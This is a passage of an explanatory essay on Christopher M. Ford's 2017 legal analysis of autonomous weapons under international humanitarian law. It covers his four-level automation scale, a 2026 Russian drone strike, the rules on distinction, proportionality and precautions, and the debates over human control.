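# Christopher M. Ford on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law

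## Who Ford is and what he counts as an autonomous weapon

Christopher M. Ford is a US Army lawyer who specialises in the law of war. Lawyers commonly define autonomous weapons as weapons that can select and engage targets without human involvement. In his 2017 *South Carolina Law Review* article, *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, Ford argues that existing law is sufficient to govern most of them. He also argues that lawyers have to judge each system by what it does and by how and where it is used, rather than declare the whole class lawful or unlawful.

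By 2016 fourteen states had called for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch had argued for one since 2012. Other writers, among them the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, held that the existing laws of war were adequate. Ford agrees with them, but the strength of his claim varies. His opening paragraph calls the current framework sufficient without qualification. Two pages later he calls it sufficient for "most types" of these weapons, and further on for those that exist or will likely exist in the near future. His arguments support the last version, but it is limited to the near future as seen from 2017, which has now arrived. He calls the weapons "autonomy enabled weapons" because he sees autonomy as a capability assembled from several technologies, though "autonomous weapons" remains the usual term.

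Ford finished law school in 2002 and began active duty in January 2003. According to Just Security's *Lt. Col. Chris Ford*, he spent a year in Baghdad from March 2004 as legal adviser to a brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division. He taught at West Point, the US Military Academy, from 2005 to 2008, and later advised Special Forces in the Philippines. He wrote the article as a military professor at the Stockton Center, the international law centre of the US Naval War College, and then became a deputy legal adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The U.S. Naval War College's *Program of Events* for a December 2022 conference lists him on a panel about emerging weapons as chief lawyer of Army Futures Command, the Army's modernisation command. *Chris Ford Bio* (2025) still lists him in that post. The Army has since merged the command with its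 training command, and Borgeson (2025), in *Transformation and Training Command activated*, dates the successor's activation ceremony to 2 October 2025. He is not Christopher A. Ford, the State Department official who wrote *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020).

The 2017 article gives Ford's personal views, and he notes on its first page that they do not represent the Department of Defense. He also thanks people on several sides of the argument there, including some from Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

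Ford's other large project of those years was editing *Complex battlespaces* (2019) with Winston Williams, a fellow Army lawyer. The book grew out of a workshop at West Point on 24–26 October 2016 that also opened the academy's Lieber Institute for Law and Land Warfare. Its four parts cover complexity in legal regimes, governance, technology and the urban battlefield. The contents list in *Complex Battlespaces* (2018), the institute's page for the book, shows that Ford's chapter concerns soldiers' personal self-defence and the US rules of engagement. Michael Meier, an Army specialist in the law of war, wrote the chapter on autonomous weapons.

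International humanitarian law (IHL), which Ford and the US military call the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Its main targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States is not a party, as the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* (2025) notes, but it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which arises from states' settled practice and binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty. Ford relies on the rules' customary status to apply the same targeting rules to wars between states and to civil wars.

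Most of the argument turns on these rules:

- Distinction: attackers must direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions in attack: attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, verify their targets, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

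### What "select and engage" leaves unclear

Ford examines the common definition of an autonomous weapon word by word. By "weapon" he means any instrument intended to injure people or to damage or destroy property, whether an army uses it for defence or attack. "Engage" is harder to define, because it could refer to the moment when a crew switches the system on, when the system picks out a target, or when it applies force. Ford, like most commentators, chooses the last. On that reading, a Reaper drone falls outside the definition because a remote pilot decides what to hit and when. So does any system whose autonomy is limited to navigation.

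The first problem with the definition is the phrase "without human involvement". Ford's example is Aegis, a combat system on warships that identifies threats and can either engage them automatically or leave the decision to an operator. In the second mode, the operator presses the button, but the system has already selected the target and supplied everything the operator knows about it. Ford asks whether that operator adds any value. If not, a human is formally involved in the decision but contributes nothing to it, and the definition does not account for this.

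"Select" has a similar weakness. If programmers give a machine two possible targets and it attacks one of them, it is unclear whether the machine has selected anything. Most people will feel that a machine given 500 targets does more of the choosing, but the definition sets no number at which selection begins. The Pentagon tried to address this in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, by setting apart weapons that attack only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. Ford thinks this only shifts the problem, because when an operator tells a machine to attack threats, and programmers wrote the list of threats months earlier, it is still unclear who selected the particular object that the machine hits.

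Some writers try to fix the definition by distinguishing automatic machines from autonomous ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross saw only a difference in the degree of freedom with which a weapon picks its targets. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, distinguished them by their surroundings, with automatic systems working in structured and predictable settings and autonomous ones in open and changing settings. Ford rejects Heyns's distinction because either kind of machine can operate in either kind of setting. He prefers the idea of Chad Frost, a NASA researcher, that an automated system follows a script, however elaborate, while an autonomous one makes its own choices when something unforeseen happens. Ford derives a test of predictability from this. The overall result, such as the destruction of a tank, may be equally foreseeable for both machines,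 but nobody can readily foresee the steps the autonomous one will take to reach it.

Another popular scheme sorts weapons by a person's place in "the loop", the cycle in which a machine takes in information and acts on it. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot complete its task alone. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene before the machine acts. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the task begins. Ford also reports a newer category, "near the loop", for a commander who can see an autonomous supply vehicle going wrong and tell an operator to take over. He objects that one machine may run several loops at once, with people in some and absent from others, so a single label for the whole system is misleading. The label also doesn't describe what the person does. The Aegis operator with a finger on the button is "in the loop" on any reading, but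 Ford doubts that operator's contribution.

### Four levels, four functions

Ford's alternative combines the OODA loop with a graded scale of automation. The loop, which comes from the military strategist John Boyd, divides any decision into observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting. The scale comes from engineering, where the researchers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten steps in 1978. The Air Force Research Laboratory had already combined the two in a table. Ford's version has four levels and describes each of the four functions separately at every level. It is condensed below.

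| Level | Ford's examples | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no automation | M114 howitzer | Human directs the search; computer collects raw data | Human analyses with a computer's help | Human ranks targets and picks place and time | Computer executes on human command |
| II: automated in many functions | Cruise missiles, Paladin artillery, Phoenix missile, Abrams tank | Computer gathers data at human direction and reports as it does so | Computer applies preset criteria, with human input at the time | Computer ranks targets; human must approve | Computer proposes, then executes after approval |
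| III: largely automated | Phalanx, Harpy, Patriot in automatic mode | Computer gathers data by preset criteria and may report | Computer applies preset criteria, with no human input at the time | Computer ranks targets and picks place and time within preset limits | Computer executes within preset limits; generally predictable |
| IV: fully automated | None in 2017 | Computer gathers data undirected and reports nothing; unpredictable | Analysis unseen and unpredictable | Targeting unseen and unpredictable | Computer picks place and time; potentially unpredictable |

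At the bottom of the scale is the M114, a towed gun from the 1940s whose crew does the thinking and most of the work. At level II, the machine does much of the processing, but a person has to approve before anything fires. Level III weapons don't need that approval. Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts for radars, both determine when to attack and do so without anyone confirming the target, though people set the criteria in advance.

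Levels III and IV differ mainly in predictability. At both levels, the computer ranks the targets and decides when to strike. At level III it does so within limits that people have set, and they can foresee roughly what it will do. At level IV they can neither see nor foresee what it does. Ford does not spell out that his scale therefore measures two things at once, how much people take part and how predictable the machine is. A weapon could score high on one and low on the other. For example, a perfectly predictable machine that needed no human at any stage would not fit any level. Level IV also comes close to describing a weapon that no competent commander would want, which may be one reason it was empty.

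Ford's table allows finer distinctions than he draws with it. He recommends the method because a system can be highly autonomous in observing and orienting but barely autonomous in deciding and acting. Yet he assigns each of his examples to one level across all four functions. Some fit their level imperfectly; a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates, for example, has no targets to rank. Rating each weapon's functions separately would serve his purpose better.

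### A drone over Zaporizhzhia

A Russian drone that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is a good test case. The small winged aircraft was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian article that relays reporting by *The New York Times*. Ukrainian military investigators examined this wreck and those from several other attacks, and they believe they can prove that Russia lets artificial intelligence choose the drone's final target. In the wreckage they found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI software. The object-recognition code on it was unencrypted and still readable, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026).

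That code is the best evidence for classifying the weapon. It specified what the drone should look for, so people had set the criteria beforehand. The word "final" suggests that they had also chosen roughly where to send it. If the investigators, who belong to one side in the war, are right, the drone compared what it saw with a prepared list, picked an object and attacked without anyone's approval. That is level III in all four columns of Ford's table.

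This drone sits nearer the top of level III than Harpy does, though. A radar can be identified by its emissions, which are a narrow and distinctive signal. Software that recognises objects by their appearance has to cope with shadow, damage, odd angles and things that resemble what is on its list. Whoever launches such a drone knows the kinds of object it will attack but may have little idea which one it will pick, or how often it will mistake something else for a target. Ford's level III requires predictable targeting, and in the "decide" column this drone only partly meets that condition.

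Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, calls the drone "fully autonomous", which sounds like level IV. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, uses the same phrase for drones that select and engage targets without human intervention. Phalanx and Harpy met that common definition long before 2017. A level IV weapon must also gather data without direction, not share its analysis, and strike where nobody could have foreseen. No publicly documented weapon fits that description at the end of 2026, so Ford's highest level is still empty. The level below it now includes more weapons, and they have become less predictable.

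### Where the legal concerns begin

Ford uses the table to narrow the dispute. He writes that the concerns opponents raise about autonomous weapons can arise only in the "decide" and "act" functions, and only at levels III and IV. He reasons that the targeting rules regulate attacks. Global Hawk, an unarmed American surveillance aircraft, can navigate and refuel by itself, but it attacks nobody. (Ford concedes in a footnote that autonomous navigation may raise other questions, such as whether the aircraft violates a neutral state's airspace.) At levels I and II a person approves each use of force, and the rules bind that person as they always have. The opponents' question of whether a machine can make the judgements that IHL demands arises only when a machine both selects a target and strikes it.

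Even then, the question may not arise in practice. Ford imagines an autonomous weapon on a remote desert battlefield, or one that switches on for a fraction of a second when no civilians are present. In either case, there is no civilian harm to weigh when judging proportionality. He also imagines a weapon that people aim at a particular building and program to deactivate if it detects a civilian, like an artillery shell that could turn itself off in flight. The autonomous part of that weapon can only prevent an attack, so by his account it can only improve compliance with the law. This holds as long as the attackers take the same care they would have taken without the detector. If they rely on it and stop checking the building themselves, a faulty detector leaves civilians worse off than an ordinary shell would have.

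The boundary between level II and level III is easier to criticize, as Ford's own Aegis example shows. Telling a civilian from a fighter is largely a matter of orienting, because it depends on how the machine classifies what it observes. If the machine classifies a civilian as a fighter and the operator has no other information, the operator will approve the attack. The weapon is at level II and the error is in the "orient" column, and Ford treats both as unproblematic. A defender can reply that his sentence covers only the concerns particular to autonomous weapons. Armies have always acted on bad information, and the person who approves the strike has the duty to verify the target. That is a fair reading of the text, and it keeps the legal responsibility where Ford wants it. But it does less to protect the civilian, because an operator with no other information cannot verify the target.

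Ford himself thinks that autonomy may strain the law on a question the table doesn't cover, which is whether an armed conflict exists. IHL applies only once one does. Between states the threshold is low, and autonomous weapons hardly affect it. For a conflict inside a state, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required, in the *Tadić* case, sufficiently intense violence and an organised armed group. In later cases, judges looked for signs of organisation such as headquarters, discipline, recruitment and training. Ford agrees with the lawyers Sasha Radin and Jason Coats that autonomous weapons could break the link between organisation and violence. One person might control dozens of machines that do the work of hundreds or thousands of fighters, with little need for recruits or a chain of command. Autonomous weapons also make the intensity test harder to apply. If machines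 mostly fought machines, a battle could destroy a great deal of property and kill nobody, and Ford finds no clear answer to whether that would count as an armed conflict.

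## Targeting: a man digging by a road and three tank battalions

Once an armed conflict exists, attackers have to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Ford thinks a machine could do part of this fairly easily. Soldiers must make themselves distinguishable from civilians, so programmers could teach a weapon to recognise a uniform or badge. The law also lets an enemy attack soldiers because of their status, whatever they are doing. Civilians who join the fighting are much harder to identify, because they wear nothing distinctive and may be hiding what they do. Under Additional Protocol I they lose their protection only "for such time" as they take a direct part in hostilities, so a weapon would have to recognise both the conduct and the moment it stops.

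Long deployments make this harder because the longer a weapon operates, the more likely the people, buildings and weather around it are to have changed since someone switched it on. The Global Hawk surveillance aircraft can fly for more than thirty hours, and the US Army was developing a tethered drone that could stay up for as long as it had power.

### The man by the road

Ford imagines a civilian burying a bomb beside a road. An autonomous weapon monitors the area with a radar that can detect a person digging and a spectrograph that can detect the chemical signature of explosives. Its programmers have set it to attack when both sensors give a positive reading and nobody else is present.

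Ford uses a widely supported three-part test from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to decide whether the man is a lawful target. The man's act must be likely to cause harm above a certain threshold, must cause that harm directly, and must have a "belligerent nexus", meaning a connection to the fighting between the parties. Burying a bomb to blow up an army convoy meets all three conditions.

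The sensors mainly provide evidence of the first two. Someone digging up a bomb may produce the same readings as someone burying one, and the rule about bystanders doesn't protect the person digging it up. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives a similar example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief keeps civilian protection if the motive is personal gain but loses it if the motive is to help the enemy, even though the act is the same. The ICRC concludes that programmers cannot reduce such judgements to numbers in a target profile, the stored description that a weapon compares with its sensor readings.

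Ford could reply that commanders often know a good deal about a particular road. If there is a curfew and no clearance team is working there, a person digging at night with explosives leaves much less room for doubt. But that judgment depends on the commander knowing things the sensors cannot detect, and those things have to remain true for as long as the weapon is active.

Lawyers also disagree about how long participation lasts. The ICRC includes preparation and travel to and from the scene, until the person has "physically separated from the operation". Ford cites the IHL scholar Michael Schmitt for a wider view, that participation extends as far before and after the act as a causal connection exists. The United States goes further and treats participants as targets until they have permanently stopped taking part.

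Ford applies the ICRC's version. His weapon could follow the man away from the road, wait until no civilians were near and then attack. It would have to keep track of him throughout, since the spectrograph may have little left to detect once the bomb is in the ground. The American version gives the weapon more time, but someone must then judge whether the man has given up for good, which no sensor can observe.

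The timing matters less if he belongs to an armed group. Krebsbach (2017) explains in *Totality of the Circumstances* that the ICRC holds that people who take on a continuous combat function in an organised armed group lose their civilian status. An enemy may then attack them at any time, but only intelligence about the man himself could establish his role.

### Four controls

Ford concedes that autonomous weapons will have significant difficulty identifying a person just before the hostile act. He still thinks the problem is solvable, and he offers commanders four controls:

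- Sophistication: use a weapon advanced enough to identify direct participants with reasonable certainty.
- Restriction: limit the area, the duration or the types of target so that the question of direct participation does not arise.
- Updates: send the weapon information about direct participants whom people have identified.
- Human involvement: keep an operator in control of the weapon or watching over it.

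He admits one could argue that the last two make the weapon no longer autonomous. Some versions do. If intelligence officers identify a particular man and the weapon then attacks him, people have selected the target, and Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, call such a weapon semi-autonomous. An operator who only watches and can intervene makes less difference, because the Pentagon definition they quote counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person supervises it and can override it. General information, such as a warning that a road crew will be at work in the morning, doesn't select a target.

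The admission does affect Ford's example of how to combine the controls, which is a weapon that operates in a small area and attacks only targets an operator has provided. He later says that a system directed at a particular target is arguably not autonomous by definition. If so, his example shows how to use a different kind of weapon lawfully. Restriction avoids the question of direct participation. Sophistication is the only control under which the weapon itself would identify the man by the road as a lawful target. Ford presents this as a condition to meet rather than an existing capability.

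A commander may not care what lawyers call the weapon, as long as there is a lawful way to use it. The more serious practical problem is that updates and human involvement both depend on the link between the weapon and its operator. Schmitt and Thurnher expect armies to want full autonomy partly because an enemy can jam that link. If it fails, the weapon has to rely on the other two controls or stop attacking once its information is too old.

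The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons from attacking people. Its argument extends to soldiers in uniform, because IHL protects those who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A weapon therefore has to do more than recognise a uniform. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate.

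### Bridges, schools and petrol stations

Schmitt (2026), in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, restates the two-part test for objects. Civilian infrastructure becomes a military objective only when it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Under Additional Protocol I, an object may contribute through its nature, location, purpose or use.

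Objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and fortifications, are the easiest for a machine to classify, because programmers can describe them in advance and they are unlikely to lose their status. Ford thinks objects that qualify by their location pose little difficulty either. A strategic bridge stays where it is, and in his view later events may change the advantage of destroying it but not its status. This is hard to reconcile with the test, which requires a definite military advantage. If the front moves far beyond the bridge, it may no longer be a lawful target, even though the stored coordinates are still correct.

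Purpose means the enemy's intended future use of an object. Ford imagines reliable intelligence that an enemy is diverting all its aluminium to military purposes. He doubts that a machine could determine this with the technology of 2017, so people would have to supply the information. Use means present function, which is relatively clear when soldiers are fighting from a school but much less so when they have put a headquarters in it. Where a weapon cannot make such determinations, Ford thinks programmers should prevent it from attempting them.

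The ICRC would turn that precaution into a general rule and allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. A weapon that searches for a type of military submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship by mistake, but one that searches for ordinary trucks taken over by enemy soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. In October 2025 the ICRC said this restriction was based on current practice. The Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 does not fit that practice, because a petrol station can become a military objective only through its location, purpose or use.

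### How certain is certain enough

Additional Protocol I requires attackers, in case of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use. Ford asks whether programmers can build doubt into a machine. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that keeps a weapon's actions within set limits and can take account of uncertainty. The simplest version would allow an attack only at 100 per cent certainty. But Ford reads the law as requiring only reasonable certainty, and nobody has quantified that standard.

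A figure would be hard to apply even if lawyers agreed on one, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 people dig beside the road in a year and ten of them are burying bombs. The weapon's sensors flag all ten, but also 1 per cent of the other 990, perhaps because they detect fertiliser or old ammunition. About half of the roughly twenty alarms are then false. If only 100 people dig there, ten of them burying bombs, the same sensors produce about eleven alarms and only one is false. The commander's certainty therefore depends on the share of diggers who are burying bombs as well as on the sensors, which supports Ford's view that lawyers have to judge a weapon by where people use it.

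Ford took the American position on doubt about civilian status from the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* of 2015, which denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. Commanders could act on the information they had if it was more than "merely hypothetical or speculative". The Pentagon reversed its position on 31 July 2023, and its general counsel, Caroline Krass, described the change in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. Commanders now have a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

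That appears to be the latest version of the rule, so Ford's account of the American position is out of date. His standard of reasonable certainty may still hold, because commanders still decide by judging the available information in good faith. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, argue in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the new wording is stricter than the treaty. Additional Protocol I presumes that people are protected in cases of doubt, whereas American forces must now start from that presumption in every case.

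Nasu and Watts worry that soldiers will hesitate in combat. A machine may follow the new rule more easily than a soldier, since programmers can make holding fire the default. But the programmers still need to know how much evidence should override that default. A lawyer complains in a later instalment of Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series that legal advisers cannot state the required degree of certainty. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, also finds that the changes create confusion about how to implement them.

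A machine has another advantage when the evidence is unclear. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), the Geneva law professor Marco Sassòli observes that people in war often kill to avoid being killed, while a robot has no survival instinct and can wait until someone or something has established that the target is legitimate. The man by the road might benefit from that delay if it produces better evidence.

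### Three tank battalions

An attack on a lawful target that puts civilians at risk must still be proportionate, although the rule does not require civilian harm and military advantage to be evenly balanced. Ford considers the two separately because he thinks machines are much better at estimating harm than advantage.

Under American targeting doctrine, planners already estimate civilian harm using empirical data, probabilities and models. Computers can quickly combine data on a weapon's destructive effects, the strength of nearby buildings and past patterns of civilian presence, so Ford expects few problems with estimating civilian harm. His confidence depends, though, on good data and on the estimate remaining valid until the strike. The ICRC notes that attackers must also count foreseeable indirect harm, which is particularly hard to assess in cities.

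A Pentagon programme would have improved some of the data. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response strategy called for real-time mapping of civilians before an attack, but that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that by August 2026 a partial restoration was possible.

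Military advantage is harder to calculate because it depends on the rest of the battle. Ford gives the example of an unarmed vehicle that carries a portable bridge. Destroying the vehicle usually brings little advantage, but brings a great deal if hundreds of enemy vehicles are about to cross the bridge. Sassòli regards this difficulty as the most serious IHL argument against weapons that remain fully autonomous for considerable periods. He argues that such a weapon could not apply the proportionality rule unless people constantly updated it about military operations and plans.

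Ford accepts most of this. He agrees that a fully autonomous weapon will probably need updates if it operates for long, but he denies that they must be constant. The value of an enemy headquarters, for example, may hardly change during a battle.

His harder case has three enemy battalions, A, B and C, with 58 tanks each. The friendly commander makes destroying A the main effort, so a tank in A is worth more than one in B or C. Ford assumes each surviving tank becomes more valuable as others are destroyed. A weapon attacking A would therefore need to detect losses in B and C.

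The figures below are illustrative and do not come from Ford. Suppose that eliminating all the enemy's remaining tanks is always worth 100 points and a tank in the main-effort battalion counts double.

| Situation | Tanks left in A, B and C | Points for one tank in A |
|---|---|---|
| Start; A is the main effort | 58, 58, 58 | 200 ÷ 232 = 0.86 |
| B and C have lost half their tanks | 58, 29, 29 | 200 ÷ 174 = 1.15 |
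| Same losses, but B is now the main effort | 58, 29, 29 | 100 ÷ 145 = 0.69 |
| B and C have no tanks left; A is the main effort | 58, 0, 0 | 200 ÷ 116 = 1.72 |

On an empty plain, these numbers do not affect proportionality. But suppose one of A's tanks is beside a farmhouse with a family inside, and the commander would consider the expected harm to the family excessive for any target worth less than one point. (IHL sets no such numerical threshold.) Attacking the tank would be unlawful at the start but lawful after B and C have lost half their tanks.

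A weapon that still used the opening value would then hold its fire, missing a military opportunity but not breaking the law. Ford's example therefore leaves out the more dangerous error, when a target's value falls. If the commander shifts the main effort to B and the weapon still uses the old value of 1.15, it will attack the tank beside the farmhouse when it should not. A tank's value may also fall because the enemy has lost too many other tanks to carry on fighting, contrary to Ford's assumption.

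The four controls work better here than in the roadside example. Linked weapons could count losses across the battlefield, or people could send them the figures. Neither method would select a particular tank for the weapon, so it would remain autonomous. A commander could also order the weapon to destroy five tanks and return, which leaves little time for the tanks' military value to change. This option needs no link during the attack and is probably Ford's strongest answer to Sassòli, but it gives up the long deployment that Sassòli was worried about.

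Several states assess military advantage across an attack as a whole, whereas the ICRC accepts this only for concerted strikes, such as several strikes on radars in a single attack on an air-defence system. It requires a separate assessment of each strike in other cases. The commander's plan could make the destruction of the three battalions a concerted attack of this kind. If a weapon kept attacking tanks after that operation ended, the plan's overall advantage could not be used to justify the later strikes.

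### Care from activation to strike

Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take specific precautions. Ford assigns the duty of constant care to tactical commanders and their planning staff, who control the use of force and have the military intelligence needed to judge it. For an autonomous weapon, that means the commander who orders its activation and the staff who carry out the order. Higher commanders who have the necessary information and authority also have a duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack. In the tank battle, for example, headquarters may be the first to learn that B has become the main effort.

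Because care must be "constant," Ford says the duty continues from activation until the strike. Taking care at deployment and then ignoring a weapon that loiters for months does not satisfy it. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. During the fourth step, the operator asks whether an attack would be lawful, whether the target is still operational and what harm civilians might suffer. If a weapon finds and attacks a tank that suddenly emerges from a forest, someone or something has to answer those questions in the time available.

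Technology can add to what the law requires, because attackers must take every feasible precaution. Ford argues that if a cruise missile has a video feed and an abort function, the operator must watch the feed and abort if the balance between harm and advantage changes significantly. This duty alone would give armies a reason to leave out the feed, but attackers must also take feasible precautions when choosing their weapons, which limits that loophole.

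Ford then considers a weapon that performs the checks itself. He finds "nothing legally objectionable" in this, as long as the commander is reasonably certain that the weapon will comply with the duty to take precautions. Evidence from testing would have to support that certainty.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that the rules on distinction and proportionality implicitly require human judgement. He holds that people must determine whether lethal force is legitimate in each specific case and may not delegate that authority to a machine. Better sensors would not meet this objection, because it does not depend on how often the machine is right. The ICRC takes the related view that people must determine whether each attack is lawful, though machines can carry out technical tasks. It concludes that users of an autonomous weapon have to assess every possible strike before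 they switch it on.

Ford's condition of reasonable certainty addresses the worry that machines will make mistakes, but not Asaro's objection. Ford's better reply to Asaro is that the commander exercises judgement in deciding that this weapon is suitable for this place and period. The ICRC's requirement shows the limits of that reply. If a commander activates a weapon for twenty minutes over an empty plain where the only vehicles are enemy tanks, judging the weapon comes close to judging every strike it could make. But a commander who uses it to monitor a village road for a month has approved a set of sensor readings without knowing anything about the man who will produce them.

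## Human control and a ban: the Phalanx gun

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. A missile may be only seconds away when it comes within range, so the crew cannot assess each one. They choose the settings beforehand, and the gun automatically fires at any object that meets them. Like the commander with the village road, they have approved a set of sensor readings. Ford still maintains that the operator entirely controls what Phalanx attacks and when, because the operator chose its instructions.

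Ford distinguishes physical control from control through technology. A mortar crew has only physical control. The crew of a Paladin howitzer drives the vehicle by hand but lets a computer calculate the firing data and aim the gun. A cyber weapon has no physical form, so its users can control it only through its code. Ford compares this with the history of computers, which once required experts to handle punch cards but now take much less skill to use because software does the work. In his view, users have as much control as before but exercise it differently.

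Ford therefore sees no legal difference between guiding a missile by wire and programming a Tomahawk cruise missile, provided that programmers can express the necessary control in code and the weapon works with reasonable certainty in the environment where it is used.

Ford derives the requirement of control from existing rules. IHL prohibits weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective, and he reads "directed" as "controlled", citing a dictionary. He adds that nobody can take precautions, or cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, without some control over the weapon. These rules require different degrees of control. An artillery crew can direct a shell at a bunker even if it cannot stop the shell in flight. To cancel an attack, someone, or the weapon itself, must be able to detect a change and act on it.

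### Skill, interface and three dimensions

Ford sets two preconditions for control. Operators need the skill to run the weapon, which includes knowing how reliable and predictable it is, and an interface that lets them make it do what they want.

Ford's evidence on skill is a 1992 RAND Corporation study of crews operating Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Soldiers with higher scores on standardised tests lost fewer of the assets they were defending, destroyed more hostile aircraft and wasted fewer missiles. Ford infers that higher-scoring crews are also less likely to shoot at a civilian aircraft, which is plausible, but the results he quotes do not measure that likelihood.

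In 1996 a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. The accident supports Ford's emphasis on skill, but it also shows that an operator can choose the settings and still not get the result they intended.

Ford's discussion of interfaces draws on a 2016 study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board warned that a machine may rely on different sensors and different assumptions about its surroundings than its human teammates do. It cited airline accidents in the 1990s in which the crew was trying to land while the flight computer was trying to abort the landing.

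Ford also writes that a person cannot control an autonomous weapon that is broken, too far away or out of communication. This is hard to reconcile with his example of an air-to-surface missile that users control through its programming, although nobody can control it after launch. The two passages are consistent if the interface has to work only while people are choosing the settings. Ford does not say this, and such a requirement would be a weak safeguard for a weapon that stays active for weeks.

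Once both preconditions are met, operators control a weapon in three dimensions:

- Effects: a targeting officer who chooses a 500-pound bomb over a 1,000-pound one has limited the damage before the aircraft takes off.
- Space: a gun crew controls where a shell lands by aiming the barrel, and programmers can confine an autonomous weapon to a set area.
- Time: a crew decides when to fire, and programmers can restrict an autonomous weapon to short, predetermined periods.

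Distance does not necessarily weaken control over space. Ford points out that a cruise missile fired from 1,000 miles away may be more accurate than an artillery round fired from ten. Autonomy could make the most difference to control over time, by either tightening or loosening it. A weapon that switches on only for brief periods is under tight control, but Ford calls one deployed for an extended period "unconstrained" in time.

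### From the open sea to a town

Phalanx is an easy case for this theory because a missile cannot be a civilian, and few other things fly towards a warship that fast. The crew is also on board, knows roughly what traffic to expect and can switch the gun off.

Suppose instead that a small drone hunts for armed men in two streets of a town for ten minutes. Its commander has limited its effects, area and duration about as tightly as any Phalanx crew could. But a fighter, a policeman and a shopkeeper guarding his stock may all carry rifles, and the commander cannot control which of them the drone kills.

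Ford's three dimensions leave out the choice of target. This hardly matters with a cruise missile, which hits whatever is at the coordinates, so controlling the place also controls the target. With Phalanx, people control the choice of target through the settings for what the gun may attack. In a town, people move around, so controlling the place does not control the target. Sensors also reveal little about whether someone is a lawful target, as the example of the man by the road showed, so programmers cannot write a setting for "fighter in civilian clothes" as they can for "fast object approaching the ship".

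Ford could accept all of this, since he requires reasonable certainty in a given environment and the drone may not achieve it in a town. His argument from Phalanx shows that people can control some weapons by programming alone, but it gives no reason to think that programming alone is enough to control a weapon that hunts people in a town.

### "Meaningful" or "appropriate"

Diplomats usually discuss control as "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Its supporters agree that people should keep some control over autonomous weapons, but disagree about how much, by what means and over what. Ford also notices confusion about whether they are describing existing law or proposing a policy.

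The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control". Michael Meier, who later contributed to Ford's book, explained why at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in April 2016. The United States found "meaningful human control" subjective and unclear, and argued that people shape what a weapon does throughout its development and use, including at the moment of attack. Britain had similar objections and proposed an "intelligent partnership" between people and computers.

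The word "appropriate" in the American phrase is no more precise than "meaningful". The important difference is between judgement and control, because a commander can use good judgement in launching a weapon that nobody can recall. Ford speaks of control, but he lets people exercise it in advance, as they can under the American phrase. A supporter of meaningful human control could accept Phalanx on those terms and still insist that someone approve each attack on a person.

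The Pentagon kept its phrase when it revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area that commanders and operators intend, or else stop or seek further instructions. It also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. It does not require a person to approve every target. Ford's account closely resembles this policy, much of which was already in the 2012 version.

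Under the directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons like Phalanx are exempt if operators supervise them, they defend a crewed ship or a base against sudden attack, and they target only objects. The Pentagon therefore does not treat Phalanx as a precedent for weapons that select people. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the policy's definitions should be updated because there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

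### Is it the wrong question?
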